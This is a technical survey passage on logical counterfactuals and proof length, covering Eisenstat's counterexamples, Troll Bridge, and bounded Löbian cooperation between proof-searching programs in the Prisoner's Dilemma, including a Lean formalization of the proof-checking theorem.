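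One commenter partially defended the payoff of 0 by suggesting that the agent might consistently think that freely choosing action 1 would make PA inconsistent, though the commenter "mostly" did not believe this. Eisenstat considered a better defence, that a counterfactual depends on what the reasoner knows. We know that PA is consistent, but someone who reasons only in PA does not. Yet that ignorance would justify leaving the payoff undetermined, whereas reasoning in PA gives a definite 0, through a link between the agent's choice and the consistency of arithmetic that nobody built into the problem.

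Another commenter noted that an agent with a search limit never reaches the longer proof, so it has nothing to compare with the short one. This explains why the agent believes the value is 0, but it does not make the belief correct. Fallenstein's example from 2015, in which an action is rewarded only if PA does not prove that the agent avoids it, refutes the conjecture in the same way.

### Measuring how soon each conclusion appears

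Patrick LaVictoire tried to rescue the idea in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop. Let S be a set of axioms, and let the distance d_S(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. The value of φ is

ν_S(φ) = d_S(not φ) / (d_S(not φ) + d_S(φ)).

If S is consistent, this assigns the value 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence that S refutes. The interesting case is an inconsistent S, which proves every sentence and its negation. If φ takes 100 symbols to prove and its negation takes 9,900, the value of φ is 0.99.

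LaVictoire evaluates an action that the agent does not take by adding the false statement that the agent takes it to axioms strong enough to refute that statement. LaVictoire then looks at which conclusions have short proofs. For Eisenstat's world, the axioms are PA and Con(PA), and the added statement is "A() = 1".

- U() = 10 has a short proof, which applies the axioms "A() = 1" and Con(PA) to the world's code.
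- U() = 0 seems to need the five-step argument above, including a proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Suppose the first proof has 500 symbols and refuting U() = 10 takes 49,500. The value of U() = 10 is then 49,500/50,000, or 0.99. A refutation of U() = 0 needs only slightly more than 500 symbols, since it can prove U() = 10 first, so the value of U() = 0 is about 0.01. The measure now gives the intuitive answer the higher value, although LaVictoire acknowledged that a much shorter proof of U() = 0 might exist.

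The general proposal covered agents and worlds defined by what is provable in PA and in theories built from it by repeatedly adding consistency axioms. With enough of these axioms, the right payoff for an action was supposed to be the one with a high value. LaVictoire presented this measure as a way to judge an agent from outside and made no claim about agents that use it to choose.

The values have some properties of probabilities. A comment under the post shows that two different payoffs for the same action cannot both have values much above 2/3 if it is easy to prove the payoffs different. Proofs of the two payoffs combine into a proof of a contradiction, so the longer one must be at least about half of N, the length of the shortest such proof. Its value is then at most about N/(N + N/2) = 2/3.

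But the values need not add up as probabilities do. The probability of φ equals the probability of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ". LaVictoire showed that this holds approximately for the values if φ, ψ or one of their negations has a proof much shorter than N, and described a case where it appears to fail. Let N be 6,000, and let φ and θ be unrelated sentences with proofs of 3,000 and 2,000 symbols, whose negations each take about 6,000 symbols to prove. The value of φ is 6,000/9,000, or 0.67. Let ψ be "φ and θ", which takes about 5,000 symbols to prove, so that "φ and ψ" has a value of about 0.55. The value of "φ and not ψ" is at least 0.25, so the two values add up to at least 0.80, which is more than the value of φ.

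### Eisenstat's second counterexample

Eisenstat then found a world in which one version of the proposal fails. In that version, the extra axioms state that PA is sound, not merely consistent. Let X be an arithmetical sentence unrelated to the agent. Neither X nor its negation has a proof of fewer than L symbols, even with the extra axioms.

```
U():
    if A() = 1 and X is true:  return 10
    if A() = 1 and X is false: return 0
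    return 5

A():
    search PA proofs of fewer than L symbols
    if one proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10": return 1
    return 2
```

The agent takes action 2 and receives 5, because a proof that made it take action 1 would quickly lead to a proof of X. What action 1 would have brought seems to depend entirely on X. But from PA, the soundness of PA and "A() = 1", there is a very short proof of U() = 10:

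1. Since A() = 1, the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10".
2. PA is sound, so that conditional is true.
3. Since A() = 1, it follows that U() = 10.

The proof never examines X, but a proof of U() = 0 would establish that X is false, which Eisenstat expected to take roughly L symbols or more. If L is 1,000,000 and the short proof has 1,000 symbols, U() = 10 gets a value of about 0.999, even when X is false and the natural answer is 0.

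The version that adds only consistency also seems to fail in the same kind of world, though the published discussion does not include this extension. Let X be the statement that a certain long calculation does not return an odd number, and suppose again that A() = 1.

1. As before, PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10". PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves A() = 1, hence U() = 10, and hence X.
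2. If X were false, the calculation would return an odd number, and PA could prove this by tracing it. PA would then prove both X and its negation, which contradicts Con(PA).
3. So X is true, and U() = 10.

The length of this argument does not depend on how long the calculation runs. LaVictoire added a note at the top of the post saying that the revised conjecture also fails.

A commenter under *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* at first accepted the payoff of 10 as a fair inference from the action to the fact that must have produced it, but then noticed that the same backward inference had made the original conjecture fail. Replacing the agent's code in the world with the action would avoid that inference, but it would miss other programs that decide by checking the same mathematical facts. The commenter therefore kept proof length as the best available candidate, because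 predicting such related programs seems to require some reasoning from an action back to its grounds. This is a difficulty for Eisenstat's diagnosis, because an agent in Newcomb's problem gets the million only by connecting its choice to an earlier prediction.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a later form of the problem, which Eisenstat worked out. An agent can stay, for a payoff of 0, or cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10. But if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. These payoffs are the ones in Eisenstat's first world, minus 5 and then doubled.

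The agent examines every pair of an action and a payoff and takes the action with the highest payoff that PA proves. PA can reason about it as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. It would do so only if PA also proved a better payoff for crossing, 0 or 10.
3. The two payoffs conflict, so PA proves that the agent does not cross. The agent does cross, and PA can prove this too, so PA is inconsistent.
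4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does bring −10.
5. PA thus proves "if PA proves that crossing brings −10, then crossing brings −10". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing brings −10.

The agent stays. Demski objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode, but not to the choice itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove its own logic consistent and so cannot prove the bridge safe.

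With probabilities, the choice itself becomes a mistake. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever it proves and 0 to whatever it refutes. It takes any action that has probability 0, which is the probabilistic form of the chicken rule, and otherwise maximises expected payoff, staying if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability 0. If the agent has proved that crossing brings −10, its expected payoff for crossing is below 0, so it could cross only through the chicken rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem again, the agent can prove that crossing brings −10 without that assumption.

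The size of the risk makes no difference. Even if the explosion reduced its payoff by only 0.000001, the agent would give up a payoff of 10 to avoid it, however confident it was in its logic. Demski adds that an agent based on logical induction, which sometimes experiments at random, might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop.

Some readers thought the reasoning was sound because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is safe, and only an inconsistent agent could prove that. Demski answered with an example from chess. A player should not reject a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate on the grounds that only bad players sacrifice queens and a bad player would bungle the rest. The player has to judge the move first, without assuming that making it shows incompetence.

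According to *Troll Bridge*, the problem was originally a reply to counterfactuals based on proof length, which Demski regards as a generalisation of the chicken rule. The rule blocks one kind of misleading Löbian proof, but every version of Troll Bridge uses it to build another kind.

### Keeping length as one ingredient

*Counterfactual Induction* took a more modest approach, using proof length to constrain a market like the one in logical induction. In ordinary logical induction, traders can cheaply distort the conditional probabilities of sentences that the market considers almost impossible. The paper's market therefore assigns values to sentences directly, relative to a set of assumptions A that may be inconsistent.

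The first attempt defined the value of φ as the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from A and φ together, divided by the length of the shortest such proof from A alone. A sentence that leads quickly to a contradiction therefore gets a low value. If the shortest proof takes 10,000 symbols from A alone and 1,000 with φ added, the value of φ is 0.1. But if φ has nothing to do with the contradiction, adding either φ or its negation may leave the length at 10,000. Both then get the value 1, although their values should add up to 1.

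The ratio, with an adjusted denominator, therefore became only an upper limit on the value. The other four requirements are that sentences equivalent by propositional logic have the same value, that the values of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, that A itself has the value 1, and that the value of "φ or ψ" is at most the sum of the values of φ and ψ. The last requirement reflects the fact that refutations of φ and of ψ combine into a refutation of "φ or ψ".

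Values that meet these requirements need not be probabilities. For example, if exactly one of four events happens, every statement that it is among some one, two or three of them could have the value 1/2. The values of the four statements that name three events would then add up to 2, but their probabilities would have to add up to 3, because each event appears in three of the statements. The post leaves open whether the last requirement is always compatible with the others, and invites assumptions about how to count proof length that would make it so.

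By 2021 Demski had moved away from deriving counterfactuals from proofs. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats them as subjective judgements that must satisfy a few coherence rules, much as probabilities do. An agent may then expect crossing to be good even in a hypothetical where it has proved crossing bad, which blocks the Troll Bridge argument at the step from the proof to the refusal to cross. Demski also argues that in real situations these expectations must equal ordinary conditional expectations, because otherwise a bookmaker could offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. The post sketches how both claims might hold but does not construct a theory in which they do.

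Recent philosophical work on conditionals with impossible premises does not use proof length either. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, divide situations into those that obey classical logic and those that do not, and divide the first group further by whether they are metaphysically possible. "If gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal" concerns a situation that is metaphysically impossible but obeys classical logic, so ordinary inferences still apply. In their semantics, "if φ, then ψ" is true when ψ holds in every situation that a selection function picks out as relevant to φ. Not every conditional with an impossible premise is therefore true. But the logic only constrains the selection function, so someone who wanted to know the payoff of an untaken action would still have to specify which situations to select. Garrabrant hoped to use proof length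 to do this.

### Changing the axioms or the notation

Even without the counterexamples, a ranking by length would depend on the choice of axioms. This is clearest in LaVictoire's measure, where the advantage of U() = 10 in Eisenstat's first world comes from the length of the proof of Gödel's theorem. A commenter on the post observed that people speed up their reasoning by adding useful theorems to their starting points, and that the contradiction is much easier to reach if Gödel's theorem is one of them. The table continues the illustrative figures above. Each added axiom is already a theorem of PA, so adding it doesn't let PA prove anything new.

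| Added axiom | Proof of U() = 10 | Refutation of U() = 10 | Value of U() = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | 49,500 | 0.99 |
| Gödel's second theorem | 500 | 1,500 | 0.75 |
| "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" | 500 | 100 | 0.17 |

Garrabrant's original comparison has the same weakness, though the following argument is not in the published discussion. Suppose T refutes φ, so it proves both X, "if φ, then not ψ", and Y, "if φ, then ψ". Suppose also that the shortest proof of each is much longer than the sentence itself. Now suppose we add X as an axiom.

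1. X has a one-line proof, while the theorems of T stay the same.
2. Suppose Y has a proof of s symbols that uses the new axiom. By treating X as a temporary assumption, T alone can prove "if X, then Y" in slightly more than s symbols.
3. "If X, then Y" is logically equivalent to Y. If φ is false, both are true. If φ is true, X amounts to "not ψ" and Y to ψ, and "if not ψ, then ψ" amounts to ψ.
4. So T already had a proof of Y of little more than s symbols. The new axiom has barely shortened the proof of Y.

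X now has a much shorter proof than Y. Adding Y instead would have reversed the verdict. So for any such pair, whoever picks the axioms can choose the counterfactual without changing what is provable.

Rankings across a whole series of cases are more stable. Adding a finite number of redundant axioms can save at most a fixed number of symbols, because a proof without them can begin by deriving them. Writing numbers in decimal instead of binary changes lengths by at most a constant factor. In Eisenstat's bounded example, the length of the misleading proof grows like log n and its rival has more than n symbols, so the misleading proof is still shorter after both changes for all large n. But if the notation writes n as n strokes and the agent's code has no shorter description of n, the misleading proof also has more than n symbols, and these bounds no longer show which proof is shorter.

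Adding a true axiom that PA cannot prove does more damage. With Con(PA), the payoff of 10 in the bounded example follows directly from the world's code, and its proof shrinks from more than n symbols to about log n. The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem shows that no computable definition of "much shorter" guards against this kind of change. For any computable margin, there is a sentence π whose shortest proof in T exceeds the length of π by more than that margin, but which has a three-line proof in T + σ. Let φ be "not π" and let ψ be "0 = 0". The conditional "if φ, then ψ" is trivial in both theories, while "if φ, then not ψ" is equivalent to π. T therefore meets the condition for a verdict, but in T + σ the two proofs differ in length by no more than a constant factor.

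In *An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior*, Garrabrant notes that equivalent proof systems can give very different proof lengths. His alternative starts from φ alone and draws sentences at random, with shorter sentences more likely. It adds each sentence that is consistent both with the truths of arithmetic and with everything accepted so far. The probability of ψ is the chance that the final collection implies it. If a simple proof leads from φ to ψ, the few simple truths it needs will probably be added before anything that excludes ψ. Redundant axioms no longer matter, because the procedure uses truth and consistency rather than proof length. Sentence length still matters, however, so a fact tends to be added earlier if the language has a brief name for it. No program can approximate the procedure as it stands. Replacing the truths of arithmetic with PA makes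 approximation possible, but the result then depends on the choice of theory again.

Results about limited proof search now state this dependence on the proof system and coding. *Math for AI safety* fixes both when it poses its open problem about Löbian proofs. The bounded form of Löb's theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* allows proof checking to use any polynomial amount of resources, so if a change of notation alters lengths only polynomially, the threshold at which the theorem applies moves but the theorem still holds. A ranking by length can be robust in the same sense if the gap grows faster than any polynomial and the theories are equally strong. Eisenstat's bounded example gives such a ranking within PA, and that ranking favours the wrong payoff.

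## Bounded proof search between programs that read each other, 2016 to 2026

Löb's theorem can make a single agent reject its best action, but it can also lead two programs to cooperate where ordinary game theory rules that out. The standard setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates or defects. In Critch's version, each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives 3 and the other receives 0. Defecting brings 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so two ordinary players who meet once both defect.

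Here the players are programs that read each other's source code before they act. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a stray comment in one copy would end the cooperation. Critch studied a less fragile program, which searches for a proof of what its opponent will do. Critch called it FairBot, and later papers call it DUPOC or DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

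```
DupocBot(k), facing an opponent X:
    search all proofs in S of at most k symbols
    if one proves "X cooperates with DupocBot(k)": cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

If the theory S is sound, no opponent can exploit this program, because it cooperates only with opponents that really do cooperate with it. Its behavior against a copy of itself is less clear. Each copy cooperates only after proving that the other will, which looks like an endless regress, so one might expect both searches to fail. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that around 95% of about 100 computer science students and faculty gave this answer when presented with the puzzle.

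The answer is wrong when the search limit k is large. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) had already shown that the programs cooperate when their searches have no limit, a result it credits to Slepnev. If PA proves that both programs cooperate, both find the proof and cooperate. PA can verify this implication from the code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that they cooperate.

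### Critch's bounded theorem

A bounded search succeeds only if there is a proof of at most k symbols. Critch's theorem covers any theory S that can describe every computable function, write a number k in about log k symbols, and introduce abbreviations within a proof. The theorem also uses a function E that bounds how many symbols S needs to check a proof. If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, S can prove in at most E(n) symbols that such a proof exists. S can also prove a general version of this statement.

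Let p(k) be a sentence about the number k, and let f be a computable function that eventually exceeds E(c·log k) for every constant c. The theorem is that if S proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)", then S also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

For two copies of DupocBot(k), p(k) is "both copies cooperate" and f(k) is k. The proof then runs as follows:

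1. S proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. This follows from the programs' code.
2. Choose a function g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that checking a proof of g(k) symbols takes far fewer than k symbols.
3. A version of the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ(k) that is provably equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
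4. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. Combining it with a verification that it exists gives a proof of p(k). For large k, this combined proof has fewer than k symbols, so p(k) is true by step 1.
5. Step 4 establishes exactly what ψ(k) expresses. S therefore proves ψ(k) for all large k, in a single proof of some fixed length N.
6. To obtain ψ(k) for one particular k, S only has to substitute that number, which brings the length to roughly N plus a multiple of log k. For large k this is less than g(k), so the condition inside ψ(k) holds, and p(k) follows.

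The proof never has to include the full regress, and it gets longer as the limit of k symbols rises only because the notation for k does. Its length grows like log k, so it fits easily within the limit once k is large enough.

The two programs can also have different limits. A program with a limit of 1,000 symbols could not write down its opponent's limit if that number had a million digits and no shorter description. Critch's more general programs therefore raise their limits according to the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate once both basic limits exceed some threshold, even if their designers wrote them independently.

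The same theorem leads a seemingly kinder program, CupodBot(k), to a worse outcome. CupodBot(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will defect. For large k, two copies both defect, because such a proof would make both of them defect, and the theorem then guarantees that the proof exists.

### The cost of checking a proof

Critch, Dennis and Russell assumed that E is linear, so that checking a proof takes at most a constant multiple of its length. Duclaux and colleagues, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replaced this assumption with a theorem about a particular theory S, which consists of PA, two constants for the actions, and an axiom about those constants. S uses binary numerals and has no abbreviations. They proved in Lean that the number of symbols needed to check an n-symbol proof in S is polynomial in n,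 of degree 16. This is enough for the bounded theorem, because the argument only requires checking proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is far below k once k is large enough.

The checking theorem took 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, working from definitions and statements that the researchers designed.

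The threshold can depend heavily on how much effort checking takes. Suppose, for illustration, that the proof has 1,000 log₂ k symbols. If the checking effort is at most the length of the proof, k has to exceed about 13,750. If it is the sixteenth power of that length, k has to exceed about 10^87. The Lean theorem gives only an upper bound on the effort, so the actual threshold for S may be much lower than 10^87.

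Neither figure would be feasible for a program that tries every string in order, but the bounded theorem does not depend on search order. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs tried the proof of cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Unlike the agents that compared payoffs in the five-and-ten problem, DupocBot responds to proofs of only one sentence, so the order affects its running time but not its action.

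### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured that, for large k, DupocBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates when the two meet. They recognized that the programs' apparent symmetry under exchange of the two actions does not prove this. The letters C and D are not exchanged inside the proof checker, so a proof about one program may have no counterpart of the same length about the other.

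Duclaux and colleagues designed S to make the symmetry exact. S adds an axiom that one action constant equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which is which. It includes this axiom in both orders, so swapping the two constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues name each program by an expression that rebuilds its code from the action constants, so exchanging the constants turns the name of DupocBot(k) into the name of CupodBot(k). A program's ordinary code number would not change in the exchange and would still refer to the original program.

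The outcome then follows in a few steps:

1. DupocBot(k) searches for a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates with it. CupodBot(k) searches for a proof that DupocBot(k) defects against it.
2. Exchanging the actions turns each of these sentences into the other, so either both have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does.
3. If both had one, CupodBot would defect although S had proved that it cooperates. This is impossible because S is sound.
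4. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, since those are their defaults.

No step requires k to be large, so the result holds at every limit, provided the two limits are equal. It settles the conjecture for S, but not for every notation. In a theory where "cooperate" is 0 and "defect" is 1, swapping them could change proof lengths, and step 2 might fail.

### A vacuous conditional in the game

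DIMCID, another program in the 2022 paper, defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues presented its game against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, as an easy exercise and answered that both cooperate. This seems right, since the conditional looks false when the opponent never defects.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID instead defects against every opponent once k is large enough. If S has a short proof that DIMCID defects, then a few more symbols prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because the premise is false. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, so by the bounded form of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's code. The same kind of spurious proof appears in the five-and-ten problem. DIMCID gains by defecting against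 CooperateBot, receiving 3 instead of 2, but two copies of DIMCID receive only 1 each.

CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", does not have this weakness. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would also make its conditional vacuously true, but CIMCIC would then cooperate, so a sound theory has no such proof. CIMCIC thus has a built-in version of the chicken rule, although neither paper makes the comparison. When CIMCIC proves the conditional, it cooperates, which makes the premise true, so its opponent cooperates too. For large k, CIMCIC cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot.

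### Failed searches that are hard to prove

The bounded theorem applies to sentences that a proof would make true. Outcomes that depend on proving that a search finds nothing are harder to settle.

Listing every candidate proves that a search failed, but this takes far more than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that no method can always prove such a failure within k symbols. They consider a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would contain a proof of a false statement. So the search fails and the program defects. S has no proof within k symbols that the program defects, because the program would have found it.

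Their main example is CupodTrollBot(k), which cooperates with everyone except CupodBot(k). It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is that of CupodBot(k), and defects if it finds one. When it meets DupocBot(k), no such proof exists, so it cooperates. DupocBot(k) cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates.

Suppose that DupocBot finds such a proof. If S could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, a few more symbols would turn that into a proof that DupocBot's code is CupodBot's. CupodTrollBot would find this proof and defect. A few more lines therefore turn a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates into a proof of Con_S(m) for some m just below k, where Con_S(m) is the finite consistency statement that S has no contradiction of length up to m. The whole proof has only slightly more than k symbols.

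Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether S can prove Con_S(m) in about m symbols. Friedman's lower bound of k^ε symbols allows a proof that short, but Pudlák's polynomial upper bound does not guarantee one. If S cannot prove Con_S(m) in about m symbols, DupocBot defects against CupodTrollBot. If DupocBot's own search succeeds, both cooperate.

They paired 12 programs with one another and themselves, which gives 78 pairs. For limits above some threshold, Lean theorems settle 69 of these, and the other nine depend on questions of this kind. To see how much the uncertainty mattered, they simulated populations of eight programs in which those with higher payoffs became more common. Two pairs in this smaller group were unsettled. When they assumed that DupocBot's searches failed in both, all 1,000 starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they assumed that the searches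 succeeded, 959 did, and the other 41 were still defecting at the end of the simulation.

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to cooperate with FairBot and with itself, but not with programs that cooperate unconditionally. It cooperates only if it proves that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. The unbounded version proves the second condition in PA + Con(PA), because PA cannot prove that an opponent's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded version that uses S for both conditions. Whether this version cooperates with DupocBot, or with itself, is unsettled.

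They remark that once proofs have a limit, a program cannot move to a stronger theory and can only use a larger limit. But a designer could let the second search use S + Con(S), which they do not consider. In S + Con(S), the statement that DupocBot defects against DefectBot has a proof whose length is a small power of log k. If DupocBot cooperated, S would have proved that DefectBot cooperates. S also refutes this, and Con(S) rules out such a contradiction. S can prove that this short proof exists, so the bounded theorem should give cooperation for large k.

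### Which outcomes are stable as the limit grows

Both programs in each row of the table use the theory S and the same limit k.

| Programs | Outcome | Limits covered |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and DefectBot | both defect | every k |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | every k |
| DupocBot and CooperateBot | both cooperate | above an uncomputed threshold |
| two copies of DupocBot | both cooperate | above an uncomputed threshold |
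| two copies of CupodBot | both defect | above an uncomputed threshold |
| DIMCID and any opponent | DIMCID defects | above an uncomputed threshold |
| DupocBot and CupodTrollBot | CupodTrollBot cooperates, DupocBot's action is open | every k for CupodTrollBot's action |

The results that hold for every common limit k rely on soundness or exact symmetry, so they don't require estimating the length of a proof. In these cases, anyone who knows the two programs can predict the outcome without knowing k.

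The threshold results guarantee only that the outcome eventually stops changing as k grows. The threshold has not been computed even for the simple case of CooperateBot, because Duclaux and colleagues show that a general proof exists but do not write it out or measure its length. A designer therefore cannot tell from these theorems whether a limit of a million symbols is enough. The theorems also do not rule out several changes of behaviour below the threshold. Each new k gives a new pair of programs and a new sentence to prove, so a program that cooperates at k might in principle defect at k + 1.

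No one knows whether the outcome of DupocBot against CupodTrollBot even stabilizes as k grows. DupocBot's action at each k depends on whether one particular sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, and the answer could keep alternating.

### Changing the theory or the notation

Adding axioms to the theory cannot make the proof of mutual cooperation much shorter. The sentence "both copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate" contains k, so every proof of it needs about log k symbols if k has no shorter description. The proof from the bounded theorem already has a length of this order. Extra axioms can shorten the fixed part of the proof and so lower the threshold, but they cannot produce the very large speed-ups found for finite consistency statements.

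Proof-length speed-ups can arise when the outcome depends on a failed search. Suppose DupocBot(k) uses S + Con(S) while CupodTrollBot(k) still uses S. DupocBot can then prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, because DupocBot's code provably differs from CupodBot's and a successful search would reveal a contradiction in S, which Con(S) rules out. The length of this proof is only a small power of log k, so both programs cooperate for large k. DupocBot could also keep using S and raise its search limit to a sufficiently high power of k, since Pudlák's upper bound for PA should carry over to S. Neither comparison appears in the published work, but both follow from the bounds on finite consistency proofs.

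The two programs can use different theories. Barasz and colleagues note that an unlimited FairBot using PA + Con(PA) cooperates with one using PA + not-Con(PA), although the two theories contradict each other. The cooperation proof needs only PA, which both theories contain. A similar argument works with limits on proof length if both theories accept proofs in S at their original length. The false axiom not-Con(PA) does not make FairBot exploitable by programs that always halt. PA proves the actual output of any such program, so a consistent theory containing PA cannot prove a different one.

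The notation for numbers matters more than the choice between these theories. If S wrote k as k strokes and the programs' code had no shorter description of k, every sentence about DupocBot(k) would have more than k symbols, and so would every proof of such a sentence. DupocBot would never find a proof within its limit, so it would defect against every opponent, including CooperateBot, at every k. Switching between binary and decimal numerals only changes the threshold.

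A constant factor could matter more for CupodTrollBot. Pudlák's upper bound, a constant multiple of m, covers only certain finitely axiomatised theories, and S has infinitely many axioms. But if a similar bound held for S, DupocBot's action would depend on whether the constant was above or below 1, and a different way of counting symbols could change that.

### How large the limit must be

In *Math for AI safety*, Levine poses a general quantitative question. Suppose S has a k-symbol proof of "if P is provable, then P". Levine asks for the smallest function F such that S always proves P in at most F(k, |P|) symbols, where |P| is the length of P. A polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard theory would let designers calculate how much proof search is needed for cooperation. The checking theorem for S suggests that a polynomial bound exists for S, since the steps that take the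 most symbols in the proof of Löb's theorem are the ones that verify earlier proofs, but the constants are still unknown.

As a first case, Levine asks for an explicit threshold above which two copies of Critch's program cooperate, and asks whether such thresholds grow polynomially with the length of the programs' descriptions. Finding the threshold would involve establishing what Levine calls the "internal domination" required by Critch's theorem, and then using a "repaired cooperation argument". Levine does not explain either phrase in the problem statement. The first presumably refers to steps in Critch's proof where one length becomes smaller than another for all large k. These inequalities must be provable in S, not just true.

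The following example, which is in neither paper, shows that the difference matters. Let p(k) be the sentence "no number below k codes a proof of a contradiction in S", and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise. S is consistent, so f(k) always equals k, and f grows fast enough for Critch's theorem if the resources needed for checking are polynomial.

1. If p(k) is false, then f(k) is 0. No sentence has a proof of 0 symbols, so p(k) has no proof of at most f(k) symbols.
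2. S can carry out step 1 for all k. It therefore proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)", which is the theorem's premise.
3. The theorem would then imply that S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. That amounts to proving Con(S), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

The theorem therefore also requires that S can prove that f, as described to S, grows fast enough. For DupocBot, f(k) is k, and PA can prove that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k. The cooperation result for S is unaffected, but an explicit threshold would have to include the point from which S can prove each inequality.

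### Simulation instead of proof

A program can also predict its opponent by running it. If two programs always simulate each other, neither finishes. Levine describes the usual remedy, which is to give each program a small probability of acting without simulating. Suppose a program cooperates outright with probability 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, on average after about 100 levels, and every level above copies it, so both programs cooperate. The drawback is that the program also cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time.

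This outcome doesn't depend on axioms, proof lengths or notation, and changing the probability changes the cost gradually instead of moving the program across an unknown threshold. Levine reports that supporters consider simulation more robust than cooperation through Löb's theorem. Failed searches are still a problem, however, if the opponent relies on proofs. DBot, a program in the Lean library, simulates its opponent against DefectBot and cooperates if the opponent defects. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with it. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove within k symbols that its own search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. Whether it can is again an open question about finite consistency.
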